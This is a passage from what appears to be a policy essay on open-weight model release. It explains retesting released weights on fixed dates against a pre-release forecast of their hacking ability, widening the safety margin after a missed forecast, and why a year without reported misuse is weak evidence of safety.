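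The developer then retests the weights on fixed dates, for example after three, six and twelve months, so that it cannot put off a test that might be embarrassing. Each time, it should use the best tools and public derivatives then available, and also repeat the original test unchanged. The repeated test should give about the same score because the published weights have not changed, so a different score means that something in the test has changed. If the score is about the same, any higher score with the new tools reflects better elicitation.

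Retesting can be much cheaper than the first test if the developer keeps its test environment. Most of Epoch AI's spending on Firefox went to work other than the six successful attacks.

Suppose a developer's own fine-tuned version of a model solves 24% of 200 hacking tasks before release. The developer is 90% confident that nobody using the weights will solve more than 35% of the tasks within a year. It considers 45% unacceptable and requires a five-point safety margin above the top of its forecast. With the margin, the forecast reaches 40%, which is below the limit, so the developer publishes the weights.

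| Date of test | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | The developer's fine-tuned version | 24% |
| After 3 months | Newer agent software | 28% |
| After 6 months | Newer agent software and a public derivative | 34% |
| After 12 months | The best software and derivative available | 48% |
| After 12 months | The original test, repeated | 24% |

The score after a year is 13 points above the top of the forecast and three points above the unacceptable level. Chance is unlikely to explain the missed forecast, because the margin of error with 200 tasks is about seven points. The repeated test rules out a change in the tasks or the scoring. The developer had underestimated how much other people could improve the model.

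The developer can publish the result, tell defenders which kinds of task the model now solves, and ask hosting sites about the derivative. It should also widen the margin it adds to the forecast for its next model from five points to at least 13. If the upper end of that forecast is 36%, adding five points gives 41%, which is low enough to release the weights. Adding 13 points gives 49%, so the developer should keep the weights private until it has better evidence.

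A record of many forecasts is better evidence of a developer's forecasting ability than a single miss, because even well-calibrated forecasts made with 90% confidence fail about one time in ten. If seven of 20 such forecasts fail, the developer was almost certainly overconfident, provided the forecasts were independent. Forecasts about the same model usually are not independent, because one improvement in agent software can raise many scores together. The developer should therefore keep the record across several models.

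Widening the margin after a single large miss is still sensible, because the next release will be just as hard to undo. But if later scores are repeatedly far below the forecasts, the developer has been holding back models for no good reason and should narrow the margin. The original forecasters have an interest in explaining a miss away, so someone else should run the review.

### Why a quiet year proves little

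Sometimes a developer's only evidence about harm after release is that nobody has reported any. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a report would be if serious misuse had occurred.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that someone will seriously misuse its model in the first year. It also thinks that if this happens, there is a 10% chance that anyone will notice, trace the misuse to the model and report it. After a year without reports, the chance that serious misuse has occurred is

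(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80) ≈ 18%

The year without a report has lowered the estimate by less than two percentage points. If the chance of a report had been 80%, the estimate would have fallen to about 5%.

For downloaded weights, the lower figure is often more realistic, because the developer has no logs and a victim may notice that files were stolen without seeing any sign that AI was involved. Some projects also take longer than a year. A biological plot might leave no public trace until it succeeds or the police find it.

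A developer can learn more from an absence of reported incidents if it makes incidents more likely to be reported. It can give investigators a way to test whether the output or files they recover came from its model, and offer a confidential reporting channel for companies that do not want to publicise a breach. It can also ask incident-response firms to record which model an attacker used whenever they find out. Until reporting is reliable, the developer will usually learn more about the danger by repeatedly testing the weights than by counting reported incidents.
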